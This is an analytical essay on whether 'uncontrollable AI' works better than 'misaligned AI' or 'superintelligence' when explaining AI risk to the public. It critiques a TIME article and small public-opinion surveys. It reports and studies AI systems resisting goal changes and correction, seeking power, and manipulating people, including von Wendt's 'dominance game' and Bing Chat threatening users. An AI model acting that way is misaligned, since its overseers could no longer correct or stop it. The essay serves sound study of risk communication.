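# Explaining AI risk to the public with the phrase "uncontrollable AI"

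## Where the phrase came from and why it was preferred

Some writers and campaigners use the phrase "uncontrollable AI" to explain to the public why advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous. Researchers who study the same danger more often speak of "misaligned AI" or "superintelligence". The best-known example of the plainer wording is the TIME magazine article *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, in which Barten and Yampolskiy (2023) warned that humans might be unable to correct an AI that can improve itself. Darren McKee also titled his book on the subject *Uncontrollable*, though its subtitle uses the term "artificial superintelligence".

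Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do any cognitive task at human level, and superintelligence means an AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people intend or value, and an AI whose goals do not match is misaligned. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* describes it as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system.

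An AI can be misaligned without being uncontrollable. Researchers once trained an AI to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners, and it learned to circle endlessly for bonus points instead of finishing the course. It was misaligned, but anyone could have switched it off. The mathematician Norbert Wiener connected the two properties in 1960, when he warned that people who start a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they want. Such remarks remained speculation for decades. Formal work on the problem began only in the 2000s, according to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

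### The Observatory and the authors of the TIME article

Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021 to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. He had trained as a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, and has written that he quit his work on the energy transition to start the organisation. The founders reasoned that most people had never heard of existential risk because researchers put their effort into research and seldom explain it to outsiders. They expected wider awareness to bring the field more talent and funding, and more attention from governments. Some people feared that publicity would have side effects such as panic or passivity, but the founders found little sign of either in social media responses to earlier articles on existential risk.

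The Existential Risk Observatory began with Dutch newspapers. It measured its progress by counting the articles in major outlets that mentioned "existential risk", and it wanted a rise of at least 25% by early 2022. So at first it was trying to spread a specialist term, not replace it. It later moved to international outlets and started surveying the public, most recently in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

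Roman Yampolskiy, Barten's co-author, is a computer scientist and one of the earliest researchers in AI safety. According to The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, he considers "controllable superintelligence" a misguided goal because nobody can achieve it. For Yampolskiy, "uncontrollable" is therefore a technical conclusion about superintelligence, regardless of how well the word works with the public.

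### Von Wendt's case for the phrase

The fullest published argument for the wording came from outside the Observatory, from the German writer Karl von Wendt. He writes science fiction and children's books under the pen name Karl Olsberg, and also blogs and makes videos about AI risk. In autumn 2022 he published two posts on internet forums for people worried about AI risk. In the longer one, he set out four hypotheses about uncontrollable AI for scientists in other fields, politicians and other decision-makers, particularly in Germany and the EU. In the shorter one, he explained his choice of words. He had found that people outside the AI safety community were deeply sceptical of things that seemed obvious inside it, and he thought the community's vocabulary was the most important cause.

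Von Wendt defines an AI as uncontrollable if it can counter most of the measures people take to limit what it can do or to correct its decisions. (In the longer post, he wrote "nearly all" such measures.) He calls the contest between the AI and people the dominance game. The AI works towards one state of the world, while people want another and try to correct the AI or turn it off. The AI wins if it reaches its target anyway. To do so, it has to plan, act through machines or people, and adjust as events unfold. It also has to include itself in its plan, since it can't achieve anything once someone has turned it off. Von Wendt stressed in a later discussion that this "strategic awareness" is nothing like human experience or emotion.

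Von Wendt's first objection to "AGI" and "superintelligence" is that they are vague. Two people can use either word and mean quite different things, and a vague problem is easier to ignore than a concrete one. His own definition is better because it describes the outcome of a conflict, which an observer could in principle check. But it is still inexact, because "most measures" has no threshold and von Wendt himself says nobody yet knows which abilities are enough to win the dominance game. A magazine reader also sees only the everyday adjective "uncontrollable", without the definition, and has to decide what it means.

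Von Wendt is more persuasive when he objects to measuring AI against the human mind. If the danger begins only when machines become smarter than people, then anyone who thinks that the mind is enormously complex, or that machines can never be conscious, may conclude that the danger is remote or imaginary. Yet an AI could be uncontrollable without being superintelligent. It might beat its human opponents by being very good at manipulating people or exploiting technology, while remaining poor at moving through physical space or using tools. This distinction is substantive, and a writer who says "superintelligence" misses it. Von Wendt did not always maintain it himself. In a forum comment, he referred to "AGI (or uncontrollable AI as I prefer to call it)", as though the second term were simply a better name for the first.

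He adds that both older terms remind people of science fiction and so are easy to dismiss, but "uncontrollable AI" seems to have the same problem. A machine that its makers cannot stop is one of the genre's stock plots, and von Wendt's longer post describes out-of-control AI as something that long belonged to science fiction. Below the shorter post, he remarked that in these stories a lonely hero always puts the AI back in its box or destroys it. Readers may expect that ending whichever term they see.

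Von Wendt also objected that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind have committed themselves to building AGI, so warning against it attacks their purpose and invites comparison with the Luddites. No company has committed itself to building uncontrollable AI, and he guessed that few developers would dispute that it would be a bad thing. He hoped to turn that agreement into a norm. Anyone who proposed to build an uncontrollable AI would first have to prove it beneficial, and researchers would work out where the "red lines" lay.

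The guess that people would agree not to build uncontrollable AI has held up, but agreeing commits them to little. Von Wendt later endorsed an intention he attributed to Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI: "not being stupid enough to create something that we couldn't control". LeCun, who has compared the existential risk from AI to that from an asteroid, could accept the principle and change nothing, because he did not expect anyone to build such a thing. People still disagree about whether a given system will be uncontrollable. A participant in a separate forum discussion, about renaming the whole subject "AI accidents", had warned that appealing language wins agreement to a broad claim that hardly anyone disputes, while the specific, contested claim escapes scrutiny.

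### Whether the reasons extend to "alignment"

Von Wendt did not object to the word "alignment" and used it freely. He wanted developers to avoid uncontrollable AI at least until someone had solved the alignment problem. A writer who prefers "uncontrollable" to "misaligned" cannot simply borrow his objections to other terms, because most of them do not apply to "misaligned". The word does not measure AI against the human mind, and it hardly suggests robots. No laboratory wants to build misaligned AI, and an AI can be misaligned without being superintelligent, as the circling boat was. His complaint about vagueness does apply, and so does his observation that "uncontrollable" puts people on their guard, since "misaligned" probably means little to someone who has never met it in this sense.

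*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), published in the same season, advised more directly against opening with "alignment". Hobbhahn, who had spent years discussing the subject with scientists, recommended starting from a technical problem such as uncontrollability or interpretability (the effort to understand what happens inside an AI model) and leaving existential risk and alignment for later. When a reader asked about von Wendt's proposal, Hobbhahn replied that he and von Wendt had talked and had made similar observations.

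However, they liked the word for different reasons. Hobbhahn told his readers not to be alarmist and treated uncontrollability as a sober engineering problem, whereas von Wendt valued the wariness the word arouses. Both were reporting personal experience with educated listeners, who in Hobbhahn's case were mostly European PhDs. Their experience is useful evidence about audiences in seminars and ministries, but weak evidence about the readers of a mass-market magazine.

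The switch to "uncontrollable" also leaves out why an AI would harm anyone. Von Wendt concedes that an uncontrollable AI with the right goal might benefit humanity, though he doubts it. A writer still has to explain that the AI's goals may be wrong and that people may be unable to fix them afterwards, which is the alignment problem in ordinary English.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on that problem, preferred the word "alignment" to "safety". He complained that people who hear "AI safety" think a harmless but useless AGI would count as success, or that nobody may ever take a risk. He expects humanity to destroy itself with misaligned AGI on its present course, but he also thinks humanity must eventually build superintelligence because so much of the value of the future depends on it. He therefore wants a word that covers getting the good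 outcome as well as avoiding the bad one.

Like "safety", "uncontrollable AI" names only what to avoid, so a machine too weak to resist anyone would be acceptable by that standard. The disagreement over vocabulary is partly a disagreement about what to build. Soares would call such a machine a failure, but von Wendt would not, since he has written that people do not need AGI for "an amazing future", including cures for cancer.

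Soares admitted that "alignment" was losing its meaning, and one of his commenters thought the meaning was already gone. Developers had presented InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, as alignment work, but the commenter did not see how it reduced existential risk. The commenter added that everyone wants AI to have good outcomes, so a researcher will take "good outcomes" to mean whatever he already favours. Public messaging should convey the catastrophe, and the commenter judged "safety" the best available word for that. By that standard "uncontrollable" is also a good candidate, and it may work better for the public because "safety" also covers self-driving car crashes.

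### Replies to von Wendt

Von Wendt's post drew only a handful of comments, most of them friendly. One reader suggested that control engineers and programmers find AGI far-fetched but instinctively object to anything uncontrollable, because they do not want their software to crash or their factory to become unstable. This is plausible, and it would give the phrase a ready audience in industry. But an engineer who agrees with the phrase might still miss the danger, which in von Wendt's dominance game comes from an AI that works very well and acts against its operators, not from a system that fails like an unstable factory.

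The same reader worried that the older terms, with their glamorous talk of immense power, attract ambitious entrepreneurs who treat the danger as an afterthought, to be handled by hiring some safety researchers. "Uncontrollable" at least puts the danger first. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI after each had read and publicly praised *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. This single case is suggestive, but it does not show that the two men would have stayed away from AI had they read something else. Von Wendt wrote that he agreed with the comment, but in another exchange, about whether to publicise the risk at all, he doubted that public communication would tempt anyone to build AGI who was not already trying.

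Another commenter preferred "rogue AI" because "rogue" has one syllable and "uncontrollable" has five, which matters in a headline. But "rogue" suggests a system that turns on its makers, while the AI that von Wendt describes may never stop pursuing the goal they gave it. The commenter also doubted that fear was what people lacked. In his experience, most outsiders already found AI scary and would prefer that nobody developed it, but they found the argument that human-level AI would rapidly produce something vastly superior silly. If he is right, "uncontrollable AI" helps most when the explanation that follows doesn't depend on that step. Von Wendt's explanation can do without it, but the TIME article relies on an AGI improving itself.

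### What the Observatory has said about its choice

Neither Barten nor the Observatory appears to have published a reason for choosing the word "uncontrollable", so any account of their motive is an inference. Von Wendt helped to review and write the summary of one of the Observatory's surveys, so Barten probably knew his argument, but there is no evidence that he acted on it. Yampolskiy is at least as likely a source, since von Wendt was already citing him in 2022 for the claim that any superintelligent AI would be uncontrollable. TIME may also have written the headline itself. When Barten reposted a later TIME article on a forum, he changed its title and explained that the original had come from the magazine, but he reposted the 2023 article under its printed title.

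The Observatory has not consistently avoided jargon either. Otto Barten titled one forum post "AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety", and the TIME article uses both "AGI" and "misaligned". More recently, Barten announced a website from the Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI that tracks how close AI is to a "takeover".

Barten came closest to the question in a forum comment about AI that faithfully serves whoever commands it. He worried about what would happen to people its owners did not represent, and thought the public might grasp this concern more easily than misalignment, which he evidently regards as hard to explain. But the AI in that comment is under its owners' complete control, so "uncontrollable AI" would be the wrong name for it.

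## How the TIME article explains the danger to a general reader

Barten and Yampolskiy raise two worries in the TIME article, that nobody will be able to control AI and that AI will serve only the people who own it. The headline mentions only the first. The word "uncontrollable" appears in the headline and once in the body, which is about a thousand words long. The body also contains "control" (in a quotation), "controlling" and "controllability", but never "loss of control". Words built on "align" appear six times, as does "AGI", while "superintelligence" appears only as the title of Bostrom's book. TIME may have written the headline, so the body is better evidence of how Barten and Yampolskiy explain the subject, and there they use specialist terms more than the word "uncontrollable".

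### From an old quotation to an AI that improves itself

The article opens with the mathematician I.J. Good, who wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The quotation introduces control in the first sentence and shows that the worry is much older than chatbots. But the article describes Good as a "mathematician and science fiction writer", which gives sceptics the excuse for dismissal that von Wendt hoped to remove. It also omits Good's enthusiasm for building such a machine. The abstract of his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (reissued as Good, 2005), begins by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

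The article next cites Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which had just made headlines by threatening users and declaring its love for them. This is the only evidence in the article that readers could already have seen in the news. It shows that developers did not fully foresee what their product would write, but not that the product could resist correction, and Microsoft could have withdrawn it at any time.

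The authors then ask what happens if researchers succeed in building AGI. Employers could start up digital workers at will, and anyone who did not own the machines might lose their income, self-worth and political power. The article presents this danger, which could arise even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted, before it discusses uncontrollable AI.

The rest of the argument depends on self-improvement. An AGI could do AI research, so it might build a better AI, which might build a better one still, with "no known theoretical limits". Machine learning researchers disagreed about a similar argument in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which the article cites later for a different figure. That argument was that once AI does nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About 46% thought it unlikely to be right, 33% thought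 it likely and 21% put the chance at about even.

### Why an AI would resist correction

The body of the TIME article uses the word "uncontrollable" only once, when it discusses an AI that has a goal and improves itself. The authors write that "there is no known method to adjust this goal" once that happens. Developers routinely change the behaviour of existing models by training them further, so the claim concerns a future AI that is already improving itself. The authors expect such an AI to resist any change to its goal, because a new goal would interfere with the one it has.

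Bostrom (2012) made the same argument in general form in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. To do this, the AI needs no survival instinct or resentment of its makers. The TIME article leaves out the exceptions Bostrom allowed, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

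Bostrom's wider idea is "instrumental convergence", a term the TIME article uses without defining. Some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Money, for example, helps both a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants a yacht. For an AI, the useful aims include staying in operation, keeping its goal, improving itself and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had called them "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom disliked that word because it suggests a psychological urge, and he pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return even though filing one serves most people's goals.

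Barten and Yampolskiy state the idea more broadly than Bostrom, who wrote of a wide range of goals. They write that an AI might improve itself and gather resources "whatever its goals are". Philosophers have since attacked even Bostrom's narrower version. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would be useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows. He gives the example that money would help him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Defenders of the argument have to show that many AIs would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show this.

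His comparison is weaker if an AI has no such scruples, and the AI in the TIME article is supposed to have the wrong goal. But then the danger depends on which goal the AI has, and "whatever its goals are" is too strong. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks instrumental convergence is partly true but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its ultimate goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The article's self-improving AI would be one of those, so his objection is weaker against Barten and Yampolskiy than against someone warning about ordinary AI.

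### The vaccine and the survey

An AI like this could affect the physical world by persuading people on social networks, earning money or hacking into machines. The article adds that it would do so "while still being misaligned", but doesn't explain "misaligned" until two paragraphs later. In the article's one full story, people ask an AI for a universal vaccine against a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. The AI works out that the virus mutates in humans and that fewer humans would mean fewer mutations, so it designs a vaccine that makes people infertile or kills them.

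The story is about misalignment. Nobody in it tries to stop the AI, and a regulator that tested the vaccine properly might stop it. The story is vivid, but it was risky to tell in early 2023, when false rumours that COVID-19 vaccines caused infertility were still circulating.

Thorstad discusses a similar example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused, explaining that its purpose would be to save lives. He infers that an AI with this much moral understanding would not follow an instruction so blindly. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do while pursuing a goal, and Bostrom argued in the same 2012 paper that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Thorstad's reply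 still matters to writers because many readers have now talked to a chatbot that plainly understands why nobody wants such a vaccine, and they will find the story harder to believe than readers did in 2023.

The TIME article reports that nearly half of 731 leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely negative outcome" from human-level AI. This matches the AI Impacts survey, in which 48% gave a probability of 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But the median answer was 5%, and a quarter of respondents answered zero. The researchers were "leading" in that they had published at one of two major conferences, and only 17% of those contacted replied. The survey also doesn't support the headline's "more likely than ever", since the median was 5% in 2016 as well.

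AI Impacts also tested the language of control. It asked one group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely "human inability to control" advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was either noise or due to people's tendency to find a more specific story more probable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison with many more respondents, surveyed in 2023. In that survey, 51% gave the control version at least a 10% chance, and 47% gave the general version at least that much. The control wording may make the danger seem slightly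 more likely even to experts, but a four-point gap could be chance.

The TIME figure is also dated. Grace and colleagues found that the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023. A newer source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which asked experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

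### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

A writer who calls AI uncontrollable may mean that nobody controls it now, that no known method would control it, or that no method ever could. A runaway lorry is uncontrollable only in the first sense, because working brakes would stop it. The body of the TIME article claims that no known method would control an AI that does not exist yet. Bing Chat's outbursts show at most that developers lack full control today. The authors also write that research shows a "fundamental trade-off" between an AI's capability and its controllability. This is the closest they come to saying that control is impossible, but they conclude only that the trade-off casts doubt on the prospects for safe AI.

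Yampolskiy had already gone further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which presents arguments and evidence that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled". A 2022 journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the conclusion. But people might still be able to switch off an AI that they can't fully control, and von Wendt's definition would not count such an AI as uncontrollable.

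A few months after the TIME article, Yampolskiy and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt dropped that qualification in the magazine Nautilus. They told general readers that if AI can improve itself, the control problem has no solution. They argue that people can control an AI only if they can explain its choices, predict them and verify both the explanations and the predictions. Today's systems are black boxes, and predicting how a superintelligence would reach its goals would take an equally intelligent mind. People could therefore have only probabilistic confidence in their control, which Hunt and Yampolskiy consider unacceptable with such high stakes. But that last step is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and someone who tolerates more risk could agree with the rest of the argument and still think the problem solvable. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that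 nothing in the real world is perfect, only good enough or not good enough.

Hunt reported Leike's reply in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, along with Yampolskiy's estimate that research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to maybe 2%. If control were strictly impossible, the chance would be zero with or without research. The estimate is consistent with "no solution" if Yampolskiy means that no method can guarantee control, though people might still get lucky. A magazine reader is unlikely to understand "no solution" that way. "No known method" is safer wording because it is easier to defend and gives the reader a reason to support the search for one.

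### What the authors ask for

The TIME article asks technology companies to employ more safety researchers than the roughly 100 people then working on the problem. It calls on experts to look into making AI safe or regulating it internationally, and advises everyone else to read up on the subject, starting with Russell's *Human Compatible* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. These recommendations make sense only if control may be possible. Hunt and Yampolskiy, who had told their readers that control was impossible, called for a pause in AI development.

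The article is weakest where it proposes what to do about the danger. Just before that, it asks whose values an aligned AI would follow and gives reasons to distrust the technology industry: the role of Facebook's algorithms in violence against the Rohingya, Google's firing of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and Elon Musk's firing of Twitter's entire ethical AI team. Yet it then gives the first job to technology companies. It mentions regulation without describing any rules or how anyone would enforce them, so a frightened reader has no policy to support.

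An experiment by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, suggests that this omission has a downside. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

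The frightening article increased people's estimates of the risk, and their support for a six-month pause in AI development, the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not statistically significant. People who felt more fear were more likely to favour regulation, and so were people who thought that regulation would work. The hopeful article seems to have done well partly because it persuaded more readers that regulation would work, and partly because readers found it more credible.

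These results are tentative. Johanna posted them before the dissertation was published and warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Commenting on her post, Barten asked whether something other than emotion could explain the results, since each tone had only one article. She agreed that the articles differed in other ways, which is why she had also measured what readers felt. All three articles described AI getting out of control, so the experiment can't show whether that wording works better than "misaligned". It does suggest that an article like the one in TIME would win more support for regulation if it explained how regulation could work.

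### One sentence in plainer words

The article introduces its recommendations with the question "What can be done to reduce misalignment risks of AGI?" Phrased in terms of control, the question might be "How can we make sure that people can always stop or correct an AI that is as capable as we are?"

The new version is just over twice as long, but readers can follow it without definitions. It also describes success in a way that people could test, at least in principle, by trying to stop the AI. But like the word "uncontrollable", it doesn't convey that the AI's goal might be wrong, and it leaves out the authors' question about whose values the AI would follow. "Make sure" and "always" also imply a guarantee, while the original was only about how to reduce the risks, which even Yampolskiy thinks research might do.

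## What the Observatory's surveys measured

The Observatory began surveying the public in December 2022, and in April 2023 it tested the TIME article on 50 Americans. It used pre-post surveys, which ask people the same questions before and after they read or watch something. The second study shows how readers responded to the best-known article that uses "uncontrollable", but neither study compared the word with another.

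### The first study, December 2022

Alexia Georgiadis wrote the Observatory's first study, which Barten summarised on a forum under his first name in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023). She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants. Each group of 50 saw one of three videos or seven articles. The TIME article did not exist yet, and none of the ten titles contains the word "uncontrollable".

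Participants listed, in order of probability, three events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause it. Then they read or watched their item and answered both questions again. Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as raised if they named AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before. By that measure, awareness rose for 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and for 40% on average. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

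These are large changes for a single article or video, but the awareness figure is weak evidence of persuasion. Anyone who lists causes of extinction straight after watching a video about AI ending humanity will have AI in mind, whether or not the video was convincing. The percentage estimate is a better sign of persuasion, though participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Georgiadis did not measure how long the effects lasted, but Barten cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

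It is also hard to tell why one item worked better than another. A CNN clip about Stephen Hawking did especially well, and Geoffrey Miller, commenting on the summary, thought Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Jakub Kraus disagreed, noting that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects and that most of the CNN clip was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, whom Kraus found an excellent speaker. The clip and the article differed in speaker, format, outlet and wording, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

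### The TIME article against six other items

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 Americans, 50 for each item. This time it also asked participants to rate their concern about the existential risk from AI from 0 to 10. The items included the article by Barten and Yampolskiy and "The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down", a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

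| Item | Participants whose awareness rose | Rise in mean extinction estimate (percentage points) | Rise in mean concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, "How to stop AI going rogue" | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | between about 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
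| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory published the awareness figure for Barten and Yampolskiy's article only in a chart, so the table gives a range. That range follows from the Observatory's statements that four other items scored 48% or more and that the two Fox News items scored lowest.

Readers of Barten and Yampolskiy's TIME article raised their estimates of the chance of extinction by about 4 points, which tied with the Fox News article for the smallest rise. Readers of Yudkowsky's TIME article raised theirs by 11 points, the largest rise. The two TIME articles increased concern equally, so an article can evidently make people more worried about AI without making them think extinction is much more likely.

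The Observatory attributed the differences mainly to trust. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. But trust in the outlet can't explain a gap between two articles in the same magazine, and the Fox News video raised extinction estimates as much as The Economist did. Length may have contributed, since longer articles tended to raise awareness in more readers and Yudkowsky's article is considerably longer than Barten and Yampolskiy's. Yudkowsky also told readers outright that everyone on Earth would probably die if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, while Barten and Yampolskiy spent part of their article on jobs and on whose values AI would serve. That difference in bluntness might well lead Yudkowsky's readers to give higher extinction estimates, regardless of the adjective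 in the headline.

The table also doesn't show that "rogue" is a better word than "uncontrollable". The Economist's item, which has "rogue" in its title, came first on awareness, but it differed from the "uncontrollable" item in author, outlet and content as well as adjective, and any of these differences might account for the result.

### Support for a pause

The Existential Risk Observatory published the same study's policy results in a second post. It had asked participants whether laboratories should take a break of at least six months from training AI systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On average, 24% answered "yes" before seeing their item and 39% did afterwards. Support for a government moratorium, if the laboratories did not pause quickly, rose from 22% to 35%.

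The Observatory reported 350 participants in its first post and 300 in its second. But in the second post it listed the same seven items and again put 50 people in each group, which makes 350. The smaller number may be a mistake, or the averages may leave out one group.

The largest shares in favour of a pause by laboratories, 54% each, came from the CNN and CNBC groups. Both groups had just heard an expert argue for a pause, as the titles of the two items show. Among Fox News participants, the share answering "yes" fell. The TIME article by Barten and Yampolskiy did not ask for a pause. So the content of an item probably mattered a good deal, and a writer who wants readers to support a policy should name it.

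These figures depend on whether they include people who answered "maybe", which is worth checking before quoting them. Before participants saw anything, 56% answered "yes" or "maybe" to the government moratorium, more than twice the share who answered "yes". PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* credits the Observatory with finding that American support for a government pause later rose from 56% to 66%. Its starting figure matches the combined share, so its "support" seems to include people who answered "maybe".

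### What groups of 50 can show

Suppose that awareness rose in 48% of one group and 30% of another, with 50 people in each. The gap is 18 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error, the usual allowance for chance in who happened to take part, is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{50} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{50}} \approx 0.19,$$

or about 19 points. The true gap could be anything from slightly below zero to 37 points. So even the difference between Yudkowsky's article and the Fox News items could be chance, and the smaller differences between the other items say less still. Seven items also make 21 possible pairs. If all seven were equally effective, about one pair would still look significantly different at the usual 5% level.

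The gap between 4 and 11 points on the extinction estimate could also be due to chance if individual readers' changes varied enough. With 50 readers per article, the margin of error on that gap is about 0.39 times the standard deviation of the changes, so a standard deviation above 18 points would make a seven-point gap indistinguishable from chance. That much variation is quite possible on a scale from 0 to 100, where one reader's estimate may stay the same and another's may jump from 5% to 50%.

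When a commenter asked whether 300 people were enough, Barten replied that it depends on the size of the change. A small sample is enough to show a rise in awareness from 5% to 50%, he wrote, but a difference of 1% needs a much larger one. He stood by the conclusions and said that larger studies by others would be valuable. His answer is right about changes across all participants, such as the rise from 24% to 39% in support for a pause by laboratories, which is well outside the margin of error for 300 or 350 people. It does not support the ranking of the items, because those comparisons are based on 50 people each.

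A larger sample would not have fixed the study's design, which lacked a control group of people who answered the questions twice but read something unrelated in between. Some participants might have changed their answers anyway, after a few minutes' thought or because they had noticed what the survey was about. The Observatory also described seven separate surveys and did not mention assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed before reading anything.

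The participants also differed from typical Americans. Peter Wildeford warned in comments on the Observatory's research that people on Prolific are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. He advised weighting the answers, which means counting under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Without weighting, the results describe the participants better than they describe the public.

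### Rising awareness since 2022

The Observatory has kept asking Americans its open question about three possible causes of extinction. It counts people as aware if they name AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they write only "technology". The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* lists the results so far: 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest round, in 2026. (The Observatory once described the first rise, from 6.9% to 12.3%, as growth of 178%. It was 78%.)

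Barten calls this a rough measurement. Some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves, so he doesn't think the 34% is very meaningful by itself. He is more confident that awareness has risen since the start of 2026. He tentatively suggests that it rose because AI capabilities improved faster and the media heavily covered the "rogue AI summer", evidently his name for that season's incidents of AI systems misbehaving.

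The latest rise of ten points is probably real, since the margin of error is about seven points with about 300 people in each round. Barten also suggests, more cautiously, that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years. That is harder to establish, because the rise could be as small as three points, which would be no faster than before.

Political lean could exaggerate the trend as well. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Concern would have risen by 14 points in a sample with three liberals for every conservative, but by 9 points in an evenly divided one. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of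 Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks from AI very serious. The Observatory's unweighted samples may therefore overstate how fast opinion has changed across the country, if they lean as Wildeford described.

For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) independently asked 1,452 people almost the same open question in the summer of 2024, also through Prolific, and weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. PauseAI reports the Observatory's figure for AI in Britain as 19%. Weighting may account for some of the difference, but sample size, survey date or the coding of answers could also have contributed.

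Limiting people to three answers could also leave out those who know about the danger from AI but consider other dangers more likely. A reader raised this objection when the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 result. Barten agreed in principle but doubted that it mattered much, because he thought few people have three other serious worries about human extinction. The British data give some reason to think it does matter. About 1,300 of the 1,452 participants gave three answers, most often war, the climate and disease, so naming AI usually meant leaving out another risk. Elsey and Moss suspected such an effect among voters for the right-wing party Reform UK, who named AI more often than other voters, perhaps because they named climate change less often and had room for a less obvious risk.

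An open question can also miss people who would choose AI from a list. About 17% of Britons did so in a 2023 YouGov poll, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted in 2024. Elsey and Moss guessed that people may find the idea plausible only once someone suggests it, or may have already thought of it but fear looking silly. If the second guess is right, part of the American rise since 2022 may come from people who were already worried and now feel free to admit it. Barten defends the open question because many people asked for a probability just give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they see no existential risk from AI.

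None of this helps a writer choose between "uncontrollable" and "misaligned", because the question contains neither word. Someone who answers "robots" counts as aware whether they got the idea from the TIME article, a film or the news. Awareness might have risen just as much without the phrase "uncontrollable AI", since over the same years ChatGPT became widely known, AI systems improved enormously and journalists used every term in circulation.

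### A test that would isolate the word

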